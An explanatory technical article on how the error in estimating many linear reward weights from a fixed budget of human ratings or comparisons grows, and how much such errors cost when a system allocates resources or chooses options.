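# Estimating many reward weights from a fixed amount of human feedback

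## Reward weights, labels and feedback budgets

A reward function gives every outcome a number, and reinforcement learning trains a system to produce outcomes with high numbers. Nobody can write down a reward function for most of what people want from a machine, so developers infer one from human judgements. People rate the system's outputs or choose between pairs of them, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to teach simulated robots new behaviours, including a backflip, with about an hour of human feedback each. The method later became a common stage in training language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

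Some learned objectives score an outcome on several attributes and add up the scores, giving each attribute a weight. An attribute, or component, is one measurable quality by which people judge outcomes, such as accuracy or politeness.

### A reward as a weighted sum

Take an assistant's answer to a question, with a score from 0 to 4 on each of accuracy, brevity and courtesy. A linear reward multiplies each score by a reward weight, the number that says how much one unit of that attribute counts, and adds the products:

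R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity + w₃ × courtesy

With d attributes there are d weights. Here are two answers under one invented set of weights.

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Courtesy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Answer A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| A minus B | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The attribute differences in the bottom row, (1, −2, 1), form the query vector of this comparison. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives the reward difference, 0.5, without computing the two rewards separately.

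In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They ranked new responses by the sum 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, giving complexity and verbosity zero weight. They chose this combination because it best separated preferred from rejected responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

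In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) justify adding up weighted attributes with an older argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and any curvature can go into the attributes. If the third unit of brevity is worth less than the first, for example, the designer can score brevity on a scale that flattens out. Interactions between attributes are more awkward. If courtesy is worth nothing in a wrong answer, a linear reward can express that only through an extra attribute, such as the product of accuracy and courtesy, which adds another weight to estimate.

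Multiplying every weight by ten does not change the ranking of answers. Only the direction of the weight vector (the ratios between the weights) matters for picking the best answer, so Shi and Knox fix the vector's length at 1. This leaves one fewer free parameter than there are attributes.

### Ratings and comparisons

A label is one human answer. One of the two kinds of label is a rating, which is a number that a person gives to an option, either on one attribute or overall. The usual model of a rating is the true value plus a random error that averages zero.

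For a comparison, the person sees two options and picks one. The standard description of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Christiano and colleagues used to fit their reward function. It makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

For the two answers in the table, the difference is 0.5, so the probability that a person picks answer A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

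Doubling every weight in the example would raise the 62% to 73%, so in this model larger weights describe people who choose more consistently. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, make this explicit by dividing the reward difference by a noise scale σ. Doubling both the weights and σ leaves the probability of each choice unchanged, so the two cases can't be told apart from any number of comparisons. Shah and colleagues assume that σ is known.

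Comparisons also hide the absolute level of reward. They reveal only differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer has no observable effect. The same applies to each attribute. If two answers are equally courteous, the courtesy entry of the query vector is zero, and the choice between them gives no information about the courtesy weight, however many people make it.

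Annotators also make some mistakes however much better one option is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. With that correction, the 62% becomes 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.05, or about 61%, and the predicted probability of any choice cannot exceed 95%.

Direct comparisons can be more accurate than comparisons derived from ratings, even though a rating on a scale of 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values and a comparison yields only one bit. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people per task. Some people gave numbers, and others saw the same questions but picked the larger of two. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings and counted mistakes. For distances between cities, the orderings derived from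 numbers were wrong 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. For people's ages in photographs, the error rates were 17% and 13%. Comparisons had the lower error on all seven tasks (on the two without a correct answer, "error" meant disagreement between people), so people evidently do not compare things by first scoring each one. Comparisons also took less time on all seven tasks, though this may be partly because one comparison covers two questions.

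For language models, reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons have performed about equally well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best reward model fitted to ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, the best one fitted to comparisons scored 92.7, and a model that used both scored 93.7.

### Label noise and the mean of m labels

If people rating the courtesy of one answer give it 2, 3 or 4 equally often, the mean rating is 3. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0 and 1, and their average, 2/3, is the variance. The label noise, σ², is the variance of a single label around the value it measures.

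Averaging reduces it. When errors are independent their variances add, so the sum of m labels has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by m to get the mean divides the variance by m², and what remains is

variance of the mean = mσ² / m² = σ²/m

If σ² is 1, the mean of 4 ratings has a variance of 0.25 and a typical error (the square root of the variance) of 0.5 points. With 100 ratings, the typical error is 0.1 points. Halving it always takes four times as many labels. If annotators divide n ratings evenly among d items, each item gets n/d ratings and its mean has variance dσ²/n. Shah and colleagues state the formula for ratings in this form.

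The arithmetic is similar for comparisons. A choice that goes one way with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is about 0.235 for the 62% above. If a hundred people compare the same two answers, the observed share will typically be within five percentage points of 62%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that range corresponds to a reward difference between about 0.3 and 0.7, when the true value is 0.5. So a hundred labels on a single pair of answers still leave an error of around 40% in the estimated reward difference.

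The formula σ²/m assumes that annotators' errors are independent. If every annotator misreads the instructions in the same way, averaging more ratings won't remove that part of the error. Selecting ratings by agreement causes a subtler problem. Wang and colleagues collected at least three ratings of each response, 3.41 on average, and kept the three that agreed best. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but the spread among those three ratings will understate the noise of a single annotator, so using it in σ²/m gives too small an error.

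Noise can also differ between attributes. After cleaning, the HelpSteer2 annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) was 0.79 for correctness and only 0.43 for coherence. Part of that gap may be because nearly all the responses were coherent, which left little variation to agree about.

### Weights and attribute scorers

A weighted sum has two unknowns that are easily confused, the weights and the attribute scorer. The attribute scorer is the function that takes an answer and outputs its score on one attribute. The table above gives the accuracy scores, but in practice a scorer has to produce each one, such as the 4, from the answer.

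HelpSteer2 used its ratings of about 21,000 responses to train the scorers, which were large language models with a final layer that outputs five numbers. It set the weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45 afterwards, using different evidence. Learning to recognise a correct answer is a different problem from deciding how much correctness should count, and a good solution to one doesn't help if the solution to the other is badly wrong.

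In robotics, engineers usually write the attributes by hand and use human comparisons only to learn the weights, according to Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. Katz and colleagues also trained an additional attribute, a neural network, on the same comparisons. Theoretical work tends to assume that the attributes are known and fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a linear reward whose attributes come from a known, fixed function. They note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, did not satisfy this assumption because its training could also adjust that function.

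In this literature, an "attribute" can be a named quality, such as accuracy or courtesy, or a number inside a language model that no one chose or named. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a reward model that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's last layer, of which there are 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. Mathematically, both kinds are attributes with weights, so the same theorem may apply with d = 3 or d = 4,096.

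Until the section "When the attribute scorers must be learned too", we take the scorers as given, so every attribute score is exact and requires no labels, and only the d weights are uncertain.

### What counts as one unit of budget

The feedback budget is the fixed number n of labels a project can collect. Adding an attribute may leave fewer labels for the existing attributes, depending on what counts as one label.

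Suppose the budget is 300 units of feedback and the attributes are accuracy, brevity and courtesy. If each unit is a rating of one attribute, an even split gives each attribute 100 ratings, and adding a fourth attribute reduces that to 75. If each unit is instead a response that the annotator scores on every attribute, as in HelpSteer2, each attribute gets 300 ratings whether there are three attributes or four. Overall comparisons don't need to be split among attributes, because a choice between two answers depends on every attribute in which they differ, though only through the attributes' weighted sum.

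In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured how much annotation time detailed feedback adds. Their annotators read two long responses, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to say why, and then picked the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for picking the better response alone. Ten hours of work would therefore produce about 86 plain comparisons, or 79 with roughly 20 ticked boxes for each response. However, two annotators hardly ever marked the same passages for the same reasons, so a tick is much less reliable evidence than a score on a fixed list of attributes.

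The overhead was small because the reading took a long time. Christiano and colleagues showed people video clips of one to two seconds and got an answer every three to five seconds, so their budgets ranged from half an hour to five hours. At that pace, one additional question per clip might double the time needed to label it. Times also vary widely within a single project. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), comparing two responses took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

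When the feedback budget is set in money, the price of each label matters. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human preference label at about $1.30, counting only annotators' pay, so $1,000 buys 769 of them. For the paper's helpfulness task, generating a comparison and having a language model judge it cost about one cent, some 130 times less. Spending more than the first few hundred dollars on these synthetic labels brought little further benefit. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that data quality limited the gains, since one model wrote all the examples and another judged them all. That would fit the earlier point that averaging cannot remove shared errors.

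Some designs mix labels of different prices. In *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), a preference alone costs 1 and a full label, which is a preference together with the true outcome, costs a larger amount ρ, so a budget B requires ρ × (full labels) + (preferences alone) ≤ B. With B = 1,000 and ρ = 5, the budget covers 1,000 preferences, 200 full labels, or 100 full labels and 500 preferences. Discarded annotations also use up the budget. Wang and colleagues excluded about half of the annotations made for HelpSteer2, so the number of answers that enters a formula such as σ²/m can be much smaller than the number paid for.

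### The question

Suppose a project can collect only n labels, and its designers are considering a longer list of attributes. Each added attribute may capture something people care about that the shorter list missed, but it also adds one more weight to estimate from the same n labels. With one simple way of dividing the labels, the sum of the squared errors of all d weights grows as d²/n. Under what assumptions does that rate hold? How much do such errors harm the choices a system makes? Which ways of asking and estimating do better? At what number of attributes does the added error outweigh what the added attributes contribute?

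## Why the total error can grow as d²/n

The simplest way to learn several weights is to ask about each one separately. To learn the courtesy weight, a project can show an annotator two answers that differ by one unit of courtesy and match in every other attribute, and ask how much better the more courteous one is. The reply is the courtesy weight plus a random error with variance σ². Pairs that differ only in accuracy give the accuracy weight in the same way. The project then estimates each weight as the mean of the replies about it.

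### Dividing n labels among d weights

If the project divides its n labels evenly, each weight gets n/d of them, and the formula σ²/m for the variance of a mean gives

per-weight variance = σ² / (n/d) = σ²d/n

All d estimates have this variance, and adding them up gives

summed squared error = d × σ²d/n = σ²d²/n

Adding attributes increases the total error because it leaves fewer labels for each weight and adds more weights to the sum. Going from 5 attributes to 50 makes each weight's variance ten times as large and the sum of the variances a hundred times as large.

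Our running example has a budget of n = 1,000 labels, label noise of σ = 1 and true weights of typical size 1, so the error in a single label is about as large as the weight it measures. We calculated all figures for this example ourselves.

| Attributes (d) | Labels per weight | Per-weight variance | Typical error of one weight | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.025 |
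| 20 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 2.5 |

Shah and colleagues give σ²d/n as the total squared error when n ratings are split evenly among d items. This looks like a slip, since σ²d/n is the variance for one item, and summing over the d items gives σ²d²/n.

### What the rate assumes

The derivation assumes a fixed label budget as the number of attributes grows. If the project instead bought 200 labels for every attribute, the variance per weight would stay at 0.005 and the sum of the variances would grow only in proportion to d, reaching 0.1 with 20 attributes and 0.25 with 50. Keeping the sum at 0.025 would take far more labels, 16,000 for 20 attributes and 100,000 for 50. At the $1.30 per human label that Banerjee and colleagues reported, the cost would rise from $1,300 for 5 attributes to $130,000 for 50.

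Few projects can increase their budget like that. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes HelpSteer2 as one of the few good sources of human ratings on several attributes. Producing it took several layers of human oversight and strict quality control, a process that would be hard to repeat on a much larger scale. Ratings from language models are cheaper, but a reward model trained on them can pick up the language models' biases.

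The derivation also assumes that each label informs only one weight. If each label is instead a completed form with a question about every weight, and the extra questions cost little, every weight gets 1,000 replies. Each weight's variance is then 0.001, and the sum of the variances is σ²d/n. With 50 attributes, that sum is 0.05 instead of 2.5. A single question can also inform several weights (see "Questions that inform several weights at once").

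Label noise might change with the number of attributes. Shah and colleagues expect choices to become noisier as people see more options at once, and they cite a recommendation to show no more than seven. Although attributes aren't options, a long questionnaire about them could plausibly tire people in a similar way. If σ² rose in proportion to d, from 1 with five attributes to 10 with fifty, the total error would grow as d³/n and reach 25 at fifty attributes. Noise could also fall as the number of attributes rises, because narrow questions can be easier to answer than vague ones. For example, people may disagree widely about "quality" but hardly at all about spelling. If splitting five vague attributes into fifty narrow ones cut σ² to a tenth, the total error at fifty would be 0.25.

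Another assumption is that a label about one weight carries no information about any other. This fails if the designers know that some weights are equal. Suppose 20 attributes fall into five groups of four, and all attributes in a group have the same weight. The project can then pool the labels within each group, giving each group 200 labels. Each of the 20 weight estimates has a variance of 0.005, and the sum is 0.1 instead of 0.4. Designers rarely know that weights are exactly equal, but similar weights also allow some pooling, which is the idea behind shrinkage.

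Finally, the d²/n rate is for the sum of the errors in the weights. The average error is σ²d/n, which rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, as the number of attributes goes from 5 to 50, while the sum rises a hundredfold. Adding the errors is the natural choice for a linear reward because the reward is a sum over attributes, so an error in any weight affects it. A larger sum doesn't necessarily mean worse choices, because the reward differences between options can grow along with the errors.

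### How large the weights are

The summed squared error has to be judged against the size of the weights, because an error of 0.22 is small for a weight of 1 but large for a weight of 0.1. In the running example, every true weight stays near 1 however many there are, so their squares add up to about d. Dividing σ²d²/n by d gives a relative error of about σ²d/n, which still looks acceptable with fifty attributes.

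The comparison changes if the weights shrink as the list grows. Shi and Knox fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so the squared weights add up to 1 and a typical weight is 1/√d. If the label noise stays at σ = 1, the relative error is σ²d²/n = d²/n.

| Attributes (d) | Relative error, weights of size 1 | Typical weight when the length is 1 | Relative error when the length is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
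| 5 | 0.5% | 0.45 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.22 | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.14 | 250% |

With 50 attributes and a vector of length 1, the typical error of 0.22 is larger than the typical weight of 0.14. The summed squared error is 2.5, whereas setting every weight to zero would give a summed squared error of 1. The two sums are equal when d² = n, at about 32 attributes. Setting every weight to zero is still not a useful alternative, because the reward function would give every answer the same reward.

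Which column applies depends on how people answer. If annotators rate how much better one answer is on a scale from 0 to 10, and all the attributes together have to fit within that scale, each new attribute leaves less room for the others. The weights then shrink while the noise may stay about the same, as in the last column. If each new attribute matters as much as the old ones, and people can report it as precisely, the weights stay near 1. If the weights shrink but the replies become less scattered by the same factor, the relative error is again σ²d/n, because it depends on the noise and the weights only through their ratio.

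The sum also depends on the units of the attributes. If a designer rescales accuracy from 0–4 to 0–100, an accuracy weight of 1.0 becomes 0.04 and the squared error of its estimate falls by a factor of 625, but the ranking of answers does not change. To make the errors comparable, we can multiply each weight's squared error by an importance c_j, equal to the average squared difference in attribute j between the options the system will face. Rescaling accuracy multiplies its c_j by 625, which cancels the fall in squared error. If differences in one attribute are uncorrelated with differences in the others, the weighted sum equals the prediction error, which is the expected squared error in the reward difference between two options.

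So an attribute's importance in this sense differs from the size of its weight. Coherence had a substantial weight in HelpSteer2, but since nearly all the responses were coherent, a mistake in that weight would rarely change which of two responses ranks higher.

### Splitting the labels unevenly

When attributes differ in importance or noise, an even split wastes labels. Let attribute j have label noise σ_j² and importance c_j, and let it get a share q_j of the n labels. Its weight has variance σ_j²/(nq_j), so the weighted total satisfies

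Σ c_jσ_j²/(nq_j) = (1/n) Σ q_j (σ_j√c_j/q_j)² ≥ (1/n) (Σ σ_j√c_j)²

The shares add up to 1, so the middle expression is an average of squares, divided by n. The right-hand side is the square of the corresponding average, also divided by n. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the two sides are equal only if σ_j√c_j/q_j is the same for every attribute. The best split therefore allocates labels in proportion to σ_j√c_j, giving a weighted total of (Σσ_j√c_j)²/n.

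Jourdain and Etoré (2007), in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods*, use the same steps to estimate a population average by sampling separately from each subgroup. Their formula has the subgroup's share of the population in place of the √c_j in the formula above. Jerzy Neyman published this way of dividing a survey sample in 1934.

If all attributes have the same noise and an importance of 1, the best split is even and the total error is again σ²d²/n. When attributes differ, the square root keeps the split fairly moderate. An attribute whose errors matter a hundred times as much gets only ten times as many labels, because each additional label on a weight reduces its variance by less than the previous one did.

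Suppose five attributes in the running example have an importance of 1 and all the others 0.01, perhaps because answers hardly differ in them.

| Attributes (d) | Labels for each major weight | Labels for each minor weight | Weighted total, even split | Weighted total, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | none needed | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 20 | about 154 | about 15 | 0.103 | 0.042 |
| 50 | about 105 | about 11 | 0.273 | 0.090 |

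With σ = 1, the sum of the √c_j acts as an effective number of attributes. For the list of 50 it is 5 × 1 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5, and 9.5²/1,000 gives the 0.090 in the table. The fifty attributes therefore produce as much weighted error as nine or ten equally important ones. Most of the drop from 2.5 to 0.090 comes from counting errors in minor weights at a hundredth of their size, which lowers the error to 0.273 under the even split. The better split reduces it by a further factor of three.

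Importance could also fall gradually down the list. If √c_j is 1 for the most important attribute, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the effective number is 2.3 for 5 attributes, 3.6 for 20 and 4.5 for 50. The weighted total rises only from 0.005 with 5 attributes to 0.020 with 50. If √c_j halves at every step, the effective number never reaches 2, and the total stays below 0.004 however long the list becomes. How fast the error grows therefore depends heavily on how quickly importance falls, and the d²/n rate applies when all the attributes are equally important.

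Differences in noise matter less unless they are large. For two equally important attributes with σ of 1 and 3, the best split of 1,000 labels is 250 and 750. This gives a total error of 0.016, compared with 0.020 for an even split.

The formula requires values for c_j and σ_j. A project can compute the c_j without human labels if it has attribute scorers and a sample of typical answers, but it has to estimate the σ_j from the labels. Jourdain and Etoré start sampling as if every subgroup had the same noise, then estimate the noise after each batch of draws and use those estimates to divide the next batch. Every subgroup gets at least one draw per batch, so an unlucky early estimate cannot exclude it permanently. They prove that the shares converge to the best split, and that with enough draws the variance is as small as if the noise levels had been known from the start.

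*Online A-Optimal Design and Active Linear Regression* (Fontaine, Perrault and colleagues, 2019) bounds the extra error from not knowing those noise levels in advance. Its algorithm divides T samples among measurements with different, unknown noise to minimise the summed squared error of the estimated parameters. When there are as many kinds of measurement as parameters and none is redundant, as when each question concerns a single weight, the algorithm's error exceeds that of the best split by at most a constant times 1/T². The error itself falls only as 1/T, so with many samples, starting without the noise levels adds relatively little error. With 20 labels per weight, as in the example with 50 attributes, the noise estimates would be rough.

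### A lower limit for any set of questions

So far each label has concerned a single weight, but two answers usually differ in several attributes at once. The pair in the earlier table has query vector (1, −2, 1), so an annotator who reports how much better answer A is gives the reply w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃ plus an error. Given enough such replies, least squares finds the weights that fit them best.

The information matrix M is the sum, over all labels, of each query vector times its transpose. The total variance of the least-squares estimates is σ² times the trace of M⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries). Zhang (2026), in *The A-optimal design problem and the S-matrix conjecture*, derives this formula for when there are as many labels as weights. Statisticians call a set of queries A-optimal if it minimizes the total variance.

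A lower limit on the sum follows in three steps.

1. M has d eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d. Each one measures how much evidence the queries provide about a particular combination of the weights, and the estimate of that combination has variance σ²/λ. The summed variance is therefore σ²(1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_d).
2. The eigenvalues add up to the trace of M, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the query vectors. Call this sum S. The vector (1, −2, 1) contributes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 to it.
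3. The harmonic mean of positive numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. For the eigenvalues this means d/(1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_d) ≤ S/d.

Rearranging the last line and multiplying by σ² gives

summed variance ≥ σ²d²/S

If every pair differs by one unit in one attribute, each query vector has length 1 and S = n, so the limit is σ²d²/n. The even split achieves this limit, so no other division of such questions has a smaller sum. If every pair differs by one unit in k attributes, S = nk and the limit falls to σ²d²/(nk). With 20 attributes and k = 4, the limit is 0.1 instead of 0.4. If every pair differs by one unit in all d attributes, the limit is σ²d/n, which is 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 for the three sizes in the running example.

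The rate thus depends on whether the squared length of a query vector can grow with the number of attributes. In the comparisons that Shah and colleagues study, each of the d unknowns belongs to one item, and every query vector has a single 1 and a single −1. Its squared length is therefore 2 regardless of the number of items, and the best possible total error still grows as d²/n. Increasing the differences within a pair from one unit to two quadruples the squared length, so the limit falls to a quarter. But a scale from 0 to 4 permits differences of at most four units, so this reduction is a constant factor and does not change the rate.

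Reaching the limit requires equal eigenvalues as well as long query vectors, because the harmonic and arithmetic means are equal only when all the eigenvalues are. The same condition appears in two papers from other fields. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011) shows that, for experiments comparing several treatments in small groups, the A-optimal designs are those with the largest harmonic mean of the relevant eigenvalues. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placement for Linear Inverse Problems* (2013) shows that the error of a set of sensors is smallest when the eigenvalues are all equal.

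Ordinary data can be far from this ideal. Suppose that answers differ in only two attributes, accuracy and detail, and that the more accurate answer is usually also the more detailed one. Of 1,000 pairs, 900 have the query vector (1, 1) and 100 have (1, −1). The eigenvalues are 1,800 and 200, so with σ = 1 the summed variance is 1/1,800 + 1/200, or about 0.0056. With 500 pairs of each kind, both eigenvalues would be 1,000 and the sum would be 0.002, which is the limit. If all 1,000 pairs had the vector (1, 1), one eigenvalue would be zero. We could then estimate the sum of the two weights from the labels, but not each weight separately, however many labels we collected.

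The total error also depends on whether the entries of the query vectors can be negative. Zhang considers d labels for d weights. If the entries can lie between −1 and 1, the summed variance is at least σ². If they must lie between 0 and 1, it is at least 4σ²d²/(d+1)², which approaches 4σ² as d grows. Neil Sloane and Martin Harwit conjectured this second bound while studying optical instruments whose channels can be open or closed but never negative, and Zhang proved it in full fifty years later. Neither bound is attainable for every d, so the best designs may not differ by a factor of four. For reward weights, differences between two answers can have either sign, while an overall rating of a single answer depends on attribute scores that may all be positive. Questions about differences can therefore be more informative when the noise and the maximum entry size are the same.

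The limit applies to unbiased estimates. A biased estimator that pulls the weights towards a prior value can have a smaller total error. The calculation also assumes that the noise variance σ² doesn't depend on how many attributes differ between the two answers. That may be optimistic, since it is harder for an annotator to weigh twenty differences at once than to judge one. If σ² grew in proportion to the number k of attributes that differ, the k in σ²d²/(nk) would cancel, and the limit would again grow as d²/n.

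## What errors in the weights cost

The harm from a given squared error depends on the decision a system makes with the weights. We work through three kinds of decision, using the running example of 1,000 labels split evenly among the weights, with noise σ = 1. The calculations are ours unless we name a source.

### Dividing a resource with diminishing returns

Suppose a planner divides one unit of a resource, such as a year's budget, among d attributes. Attribute j gets the share x_j, and the planner wants to maximise

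Σ v_j log x_j

where v_j is the attribute's weight. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since raising a share from 1% to 2% adds as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. A little more of the resource adds v_j/x_j per unit when it goes to attribute j. If these gains differed, the planner could do better by moving some of the resource from a low gain to a high one, so at the best division they are all equal. The best share is therefore proportional to the weight.

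Let every true weight be 1, so that the best share is 1/d. The planner only has the estimates 1 + e_j, whose errors e_j have mean ē, and so gives attribute j the share (1 + e_j)/(d(1 + ē)). Subtracting the resulting welfare from the best attainable welfare gives

loss = d log(1 + ē) − Σ log(1 + e_j)

For small errors, log(1 + e) is close to e − e²/2. The linear terms cancel because the errors add up to dē, which leaves

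loss ≈ ½ Σ (e_j − ē)²

This is half the summed squared deviation of the errors from their mean. The mean itself costs nothing, because overestimating every weight by 10% leaves all the shares unchanged. Each error has variance σ²d/n, and the squared deviations of d independent errors from their own mean add up to d − 1 times that variance on average, so

expected loss ≈ (d − 1)σ²d/(2n)

The loss is second-order, so it grows with the square of the error. With two attributes of weight 1, the best division is 50:50. Estimates of 1.1 and 0.9 lead to 55:45 and a loss of 0.010, while estimates of 1.2 and 0.8 lead to 60:40 and a loss of 0.041, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. The first bit of resource that the planner misplaces causes almost no loss, because at the best division both attributes gain equally from it. As the shares move apart, the resource starts to do noticeably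 more good for the attribute with the smaller share.

| Attributes (d) | Expected loss in total welfare | Expected loss in average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.0095 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 0.0245 |

The last column can be read as an equivalent budget cut. Cutting the whole budget by 2.4% lowers every log x_j by about 0.0245, so with 50 attributes the errors do as much damage as a 2.4% cut. With 5 attributes they do as much as a 0.2% cut.

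How fast the loss grows depends on whether adding attributes increases what is at stake. If each attribute is the welfare of one more town, the stakes add up, and the total loss grows as d²/n. If fifty attributes describe in finer detail the same stakes that five used to describe, welfare is better measured as an average over attributes, and its loss grows as d/n.

The d/n rate also holds only if the noise shrinks along with the weights. If every weight is 1/d and the label noise stays at 1, the expected loss is about (d − 1)σ²d²/(2n), which grows as d³/n. For five attributes, the loss is 0.05, equivalent to about 5% of the budget. For twenty attributes, each weight is 0.05 and its typical error is 0.14, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

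### Large errors and small weights

The approximation replaces a logarithm with a parabola, so it is accurate only near the true weight. Suppose one of many weights has a true value of 1 and the planner gets only that weight wrong.

| Estimate of a weight of 1 | Second-order loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | infinite |

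Underestimating a weight causes more loss than overestimating it by the same amount, and an estimate of zero is disastrous because the planner then allocates nothing to that attribute. In the running example with 50 attributes, the typical error is 0.22 and estimates that low are very rare. Including the next term of the expansion raises the expected loss only from 1.2 to about 1.3.

When the true weights differ, the loss becomes

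½ [Σ e_j²/v_j − (Σ e_j)²/Σ v_j]

The same error thus causes about ten times as much loss in a weight of 0.1 as in a weight of 1, but the formula holds only when the error is small compared with the weight. In the earlier case of 50 attributes and a weight vector of length 1, each weight is 0.14 with a typical error of 0.22, so if the errors are normally distributed, about a quarter of the estimates are zero or negative. The planner would then need a rule that limits the loss, such as guaranteeing every attribute a tenth of an equal share. When the best division is equal, this rule caps the loss from any one attribute at log 10 (about 2.3) times its weight.

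### A linear reward over a ball

The logarithm stops the planner from putting everything into one attribute. With a linear reward, a limit on the options has to do this instead. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a content recommendation example in which utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the feasible options form a ball of radius 10. The best option sets every attribute to 5, for a utility of 20. The paper uses the example to study attributes that designers leave out, but the example also works for attributes they include with the wrong weights.

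If the options form a ball of radius 1, the best option under the true weights w points in the direction of w and has reward ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. A program that has only the estimates ŵ = w + e, where e is the error, picks the option in the direction of ŵ. The true reward of that option is ‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w.

When there are many attributes, the error vector e is nearly perpendicular to w, because only one of the d directions lies along w. By Pythagoras, the length of ŵ is then about √(‖w‖² + ‖e‖²), and ‖e‖² is the summed squared error, σ²d²/n. Dividing ‖w‖ by the length of ŵ gives the cosine:

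share of attainable reward ≈ 1/√(1 + r), where r = σ²d²/(n‖w‖²)

The relative error r from the previous section is σ²d/n for weights of size 1 and σ²d²/n for a weight vector of length 1.

| Attributes (d) | Share obtained, weights of size 1 | Share obtained, length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 99.0% | 84.5% |
| 50 | 97.6% | 53.5% |

For small r the share is about 1 − r/2, so the loss is again second-order. For r = 2.5, the bottom right case, that approximation would give −25%, but the actual share is 53.5%, even though the summed squared error is larger than it would be with every weight set to zero. The estimated weight vector is much too long, but it still points roughly the right way, and over a ball only its direction matters.

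The loss is second-order because the surface of the ball is curved, and this affects systems that learn while they act. In *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008) study a program that chooses an option from the unit sphere in each of T rounds and sees only a noisy reward. They prove that any method loses at least order d√T in total reward in the worst case, and that a simple method matches this rate by alternating between testing options and acting on its estimates.

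A rough calculation with the d²/n rate gives the same answer. Testing for n rounds causes a loss of about n, and acting on the estimates for T rounds causes a loss of about T × d²/n. The total loss is smallest, about 2d√T, when n is about d√T. If the loss from acting were proportional to the error itself, d/√n, the smallest total would grow as T^(2/3), which is much worse over a long run.

Ezer, Peled-Cohen and Mansour (2026) point out in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Parameter Noise* that their method needs the length of the weight vector to stay away from zero. For small errors the loss is about σ²d²/(2n‖w‖), which grows as the true vector gets shorter because a given error then turns the estimate further away from it.

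Ezer and colleagues also study noise that comes from differences between users. Each reward reflects the weights of a randomly drawn user, and the aim is to do well for the average user. They bound the reward of every option, so the variances of the weights across users add up to at most a constant, however many attributes there are. Splitting the labels evenly then gives a summed squared error of order d/n, and their loss over T rounds on the ball is of order √(dT) instead of d√T. Disagreement between people can therefore be less harmful than an equally large random error in every answer, at least when the goal is to serve the average user.

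### Inflated forecasts

A program that maximises reward under estimated weights also predicts how much reward it will get. When the options form a ball, that prediction is the length of ŵ, about ‖w‖√(1 + r). The reward it actually gets is about ‖w‖/√(1 + r), so the prediction is too high by a factor of 1 + r. With 50 attributes and a weight vector of length 1, the program predicts 1.87 and gets 0.53, while the best option would have given 1. The prediction is too high even though each weight estimate is unbiased, because the program tends to choose options whose reward the errors overstate.

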